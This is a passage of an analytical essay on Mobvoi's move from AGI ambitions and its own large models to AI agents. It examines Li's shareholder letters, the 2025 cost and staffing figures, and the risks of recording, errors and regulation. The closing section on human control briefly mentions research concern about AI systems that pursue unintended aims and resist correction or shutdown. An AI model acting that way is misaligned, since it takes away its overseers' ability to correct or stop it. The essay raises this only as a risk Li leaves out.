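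The rest of the announcement is mostly about voiceovers, avatars, agents and devices. Mobvoi wanted to improve its models through use and put them into more products, a business plan that would make sense whether AGI arrived in three years or 30. By the 2025 annual report, the term AGI no longer appeared in Li's letter to shareholders. His stated goal in the letter was for Mobvoi to become a leading "AI-native technology company". He may have changed his mind about AGI, or found another term that suited the products better.

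Putting products first would not make Li unusual among Chinese executives. USCC describes a Chinese approach in which leadership comes from using AI throughout the economy and improving it as people use it. Brookings contrasts this with an American preoccupation with a race to AGI, which it defines as systems that match or exceed people across most cognitive tasks. This contrast is oversimplified, since DeepSeek set out to study AGI and Tang's company helped host a conference named after AGI. But it fits Mobvoi, whose plans focus much more on selling AI than on reaching human-level intelligence.

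After Sora appeared, Zhou Hongyi said that it could cut the wait for AGI from ten years to one or two, which would mean AGI by about February 2026. His reasoning has some logic, since OpenAI had described Sora as a step towards simulating the physical world. To continue a video convincingly, a model has to keep track of how things move and where they go when something hides them. A model that learned enough of this might understand the world well enough to act in it.

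The weakness is that a video can look right even if the model hasn't learned the physics behind it. OpenAI later took a more modest view of the first Sora. In *Sora 2 is here*, the company compared the February 2024 model to GPT-1, its first GPT language model, which came out more than four years before ChatGPT. It wrote that video generation had only started to seem to work at that stage, and that simple behaviours such as object permanence (a thing still exists when it is out of sight) had emerged from more pretraining.

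Zhou's prediction was probably too early. METR's 27-hour result is for largely software tasks with checkable answers, and most intellectual work is less tidy. Still, the same measure was about one hour in March 2025, and at that rate of improvement, Zhou's initial estimate of ten years now looks like the worse guess. Much of the progress came from language models that learned to reason and use tools, so he may have been more accurate about how fast AI would improve than about how it would do so.

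## AI agents, work and risk

Li told TMTPost in June 2025 why Mobvoi had given up competing in large models. "Large models are not something we can afford to play with," he said at the launch of a voice recorder, adding that only a few companies in the world could survive in that business. He also admitted that Mobvoi had shelved development of Sequence Monkey two months after launching it, because the research cost too much and the competition was too strong.

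That would date the decision to about June 2023, a month after Mobvoi applied to list and ten months before it sold shares to the public. The date comes from TMTPost's paraphrase, not a quotation, and is hard to reconcile with Mobvoi's offer of Sequence Monkey to developers who lost access to OpenAI in June 2024. Perhaps the company kept selling a model it had stopped improving. Still, the interview leaves little doubt that Mobvoi no longer trains a large model.

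Li partly blamed the Chinese market. In the United States, he said, a founder whose large model was popular with customers would make money or find a buyer, but "in China, that's not how the game is played". His claim is too strong, since Meituan bought Wang Huiwen's start-up and Zhipu went public.

Li turned instead to AI agents. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. A company can build one on somebody else's model. Shadow AI, the agent software in Mobvoi's recorder, uses models such as DeepSeek-R1.

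Li's letters to shareholders changed subject too. In the letter for 2024, in Mobvoi's *2024 年度報告* (2025), he emphasised sales of AIGC products, which had grown 88.5% to RMB 221.7 million, as proof that Mobvoi deserved to be called the first AIGC stock. A year later he opened with "organizational AI-ization", meaning rebuilding the company around agents. The change suited Mobvoi, because its AIGC sales must have fallen by about a third or more in 2025, when all its software together brought in RMB 148.8 million.

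### How the company is supposed to work

Li's plan starts with recording conversations, because much of what people in a company know never gets written down, such as why a customer turned down a feature or who agreed to move a deadline. Mobvoi's TicNote, a 3 mm thick recorder that attaches magnetically to the back of a phone, can record for more than 20 hours, and Shadow AI transcribes and summarises the conversation. A newer watch does this without a phone, according to McNeal (2026) in *Mobvoi’s TicNote Watch is built for nonstop note-taking without a smartphone*.

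The software then gathers each project's conversations and documents into a shared knowledge base, which the team and the agents keep up to date. In the 2025 letter, published by Mobvoi, Li says the aim is to move from people looking for information to "knowledge actively serving decision-making". For example, when an engineer starts on a feature, an agent could warn them that a customer rejected something similar in March.

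Staff also use agents to do work outside their speciality. CodeBanana, Mobvoi's online coding platform, is meant to let a product manager make a prototype without an engineer, and an engineer deliver a whole project alone. Li calls people who work this way full-stack employees. He borrows the term from software, where a full-stack engineer builds the part of a program that users see and the part that runs on the server.

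Li expects this to flatten the hierarchy, which is plausible because managers spend much of their time passing on information and coordinating specialists. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk, so five specialists have ten pairs, while two full-stack employees have one. Li also says CodeBanana deals with a problem he calls "individual efficiency but overall disconnection". A company gains little if everybody writes faster but the work still waits a week at each handover.

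But somebody has to judge the work. A product manager who can't read code can see that a prototype works on screen, but not that it stores passwords carelessly. Review may therefore use up the time saved on handovers. Recording also changes what people say. If staff share their doubts about a project only in unrecorded conversations, the knowledge base will lack some of the information that Li most wants to capture.

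A flat organisation can still be centralised. Li is both chairman and chief executive, contrary to Hong Kong's corporate governance code, and the board defends this partly on the grounds that it lets the company decide quickly. With fewer managers between him and his staff, Li would have more direct influence over their work. With about 150 full-time employees, Mobvoi needs few layers of management even without agents. Li wants to sell CodeBanana to other companies as an "operating system for AI-native organizations", and a company of 10,000 people would be a much harder test.

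"A single engineer can now build an entire product," Li told TMTPost. The interview as reported includes no example, so it is unclear what the engineer built, how long it took or whether customers used it. METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete was about an hour in March 2025, so an engineer that summer would have had to divide the product into many small tasks and check each result. That could work for a simple app but seems less likely to work for all of a watch's software. The claim has become more plausible as models have improved.

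Li's evidence for CodeBanana itself is a top-four place in a daily ranking on Product Hunt, a site where people vote for new products. The ranking measures interest at launch and gives little indication of how much software people later finished with CodeBanana.

### What the 2025 figures can show

In the letter, Li offers two numbers as evidence that the reorganisation worked. One is the 54.7% fall in "operating costs", a figure that fits only administrative expenses. The other is a 22.5% rise in revenue per employee. Total revenue fell by 17.2% in the same year, so the number of employees must have fallen as well:

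0.828 ÷ 1.225 ≈ 0.676

That is about 32% fewer people. If Li used year-end staff numbers, the 150 employees at the end of 2025 imply about 222 a year earlier.

Revenue per employee can rise without anyone working differently. Suppose Mobvoi had closed a department of 72 people that brought in RMB 67 million, and everyone else had carried on as before. Revenue would have fallen from RMB 390 million to RMB 323 million, and revenue per employee would have risen by the same 22.5%. Mobvoi did have work to wind down, because its revenue from enterprise customers had fallen by nearly 93% in 2024, to RMB 16.4 million, and some of the people who served them may no longer have had enough to do.

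The measure also makes a company look better when it sells more hardware, because much of a device's price covers the cost of making it. Gross profit per employee, which excludes those costs, rose by about 18%. That is still a considerable improvement, but closing the imaginary department could raise this figure too.

Mobvoi gives reasons for each fall in its costs, and agents account for only some of them:

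| Cost | Fall in 2025 (RMB million) | Mobvoi's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Selling and marketing | 69.4 | Lower service fees for software |
| Research and development | 59.2 | Fewer inefficient projects; agents reduced labour and outside development costs |
| Administration | 48.3 | No listing costs in 2025; a simpler organisation |
| Cost of sales | 25.6 | Lower software costs, which Mobvoi credits partly to agents |

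Mobvoi does not attribute its largest saving to agents. If agents did reduce costs, they most likely did so in research, since writing code is one of the things they do best. But Mobvoi does not say how much of the research saving came from agents and how much from dropping projects.

Staff costs, including directors' pay, were RMB 86.4 million in 2025. If average pay stayed the same, a 32% cut in staff would have saved roughly RMB 41 million. The four costs in the table fell by a total of RMB 202.5 million. Even if agents had replaced everyone who left, the saving on pay would account for only about a fifth of that reduction. Agents could have saved more by replacing outside contractors, but Mobvoi gives no figure for that.

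The company had strong reasons to cut anyway. Its shares stood at HK$0.35 the day before the TicNote launch, less than a tenth of the lowest price in the offer range 14 months earlier, and it was still losing money. Li may be right that the company became faster, but annual totals can't establish it. To isolate the effect of agents, Mobvoi would need to compare similar projects done with and without them, including the time each took and the number of faults that customers found.

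### Jobs

In the letter and the TMTPost interview, Li discusses how his own company should work and doesn't forecast employment in general. His formula for the future company, "Human Employees × AI Agent", suggests that agents will multiply what people can do, but it doesn't specify how many people the company will employ.

Suppose agents let one engineer do the work of three. A company with plenty of demand can build three times as much, while one with falling sales may keep only a third of its engineers. In 2025 Mobvoi was closer to the second case. In the two documents, Mobvoi comes closest to admitting that agents replaced workers when it states that they reduced labour costs. That statement appears in management's review of the results, not in Li's letter.

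Li writes in his letter to shareholders that shared knowledge frees a company from relying on individual experience and reduces the damage when people leave. This could weaken workers' bargaining power, because employers keep people and pay them well partly for experience that nobody else has. An employee who helps build the knowledge base may be making herself easier to replace. Li gives only the company's side, as one would expect in such a letter.

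### Misuse, errors and regulation

Mobvoi's synthetic voices and talking avatars could help a fraudster impersonate somebody, especially because its dubbing tool keeps the original speaker's voice. Li does not discuss impersonation in the 2025 letter. He also does not discuss consent to recording, although he wants to sell to lawyers, doctors and consultants, whose clients expect confidentiality. McNeal lists journalists and healthcare providers among the likely customers for the TicNote Watch. A patient may not notice a watch recording, but could see a phone on the table.

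False content can also arise by accident. Mobvoi sells a version of its recording earphones for investment research. If the software transcribes "15%" as "50%" in a company's growth forecast, the mistake can pass into the summary and the knowledge base, and then into an analyst's recommendation. Mobvoi's older systems, which chained separate models together, also passed errors from one step to the next.

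In Li's design, team members maintain the knowledge base together with the AI, so they can correct it, but he presents this as a way to accumulate knowledge, not as a safeguard. Summaries may even discourage checking, because customers pay for them to avoid listening to the meeting again.

China's interim rules on generative AI cover some of this. They took effect in August 2023, after Mobvoi applied to list but before it listed. Providers are responsible for the content their services generate. They must use lawfully sourced training data and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt tools that a company uses only internally. They are therefore more relevant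 to Mobvoi's voice and avatar tools than to its reorganisation.

Mobvoi's April 2024 prospectus has 48 pages of risk factors and a 41-page overview of regulation. As a director, Li shares legal responsibility for the document, but companies and their lawyers write such sections to meet disclosure requirements and protect themselves if something goes wrong. A warning there that a rule could hurt the business would not show whether Li considered the rule too strict, too weak or about right.

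Li gives no opinion on AI regulation in the 2025 letter or the TMTPost interview. TMTPost reports his remark about how the game works in China as part of his argument that entrepreneurs there must fight against scale and established companies, rather than as a complaint about the government.

### Human control

Li wants agents to act more independently. In his plans for 2026, Shadow AI moves from understanding and answering questions to "autonomous execution". If an agent sends an email instead of only drafting it, for example, a person no longer decides whether it goes out. Li also wants AI to take part in every decision the company makes, though people could still have the final word. He does not explain in the letter which actions would need approval, or who would be responsible for a mistake.

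Researchers who worry about loss of human control usually mean something more serious: AI systems that pursue aims people did not intend and resist correction or shutdown. Catastrophic risk is broader and includes people deliberately using AI to cause mass deaths, for instance with a biological weapon. Li discusses neither in the letter or the interview. This is weak evidence about his opinions, because the letter reviewed the year's results and the interview accompanied the launch of a recorder. He may have had no reason to mention these risks even if he is very worried about them.

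Mobvoi has stopped developing large models, so DeepSeek and other developers determine much of how the models behind its agents behave through training. But Mobvoi still decides which tools and data its agents can access, and whether they must ask before acting.
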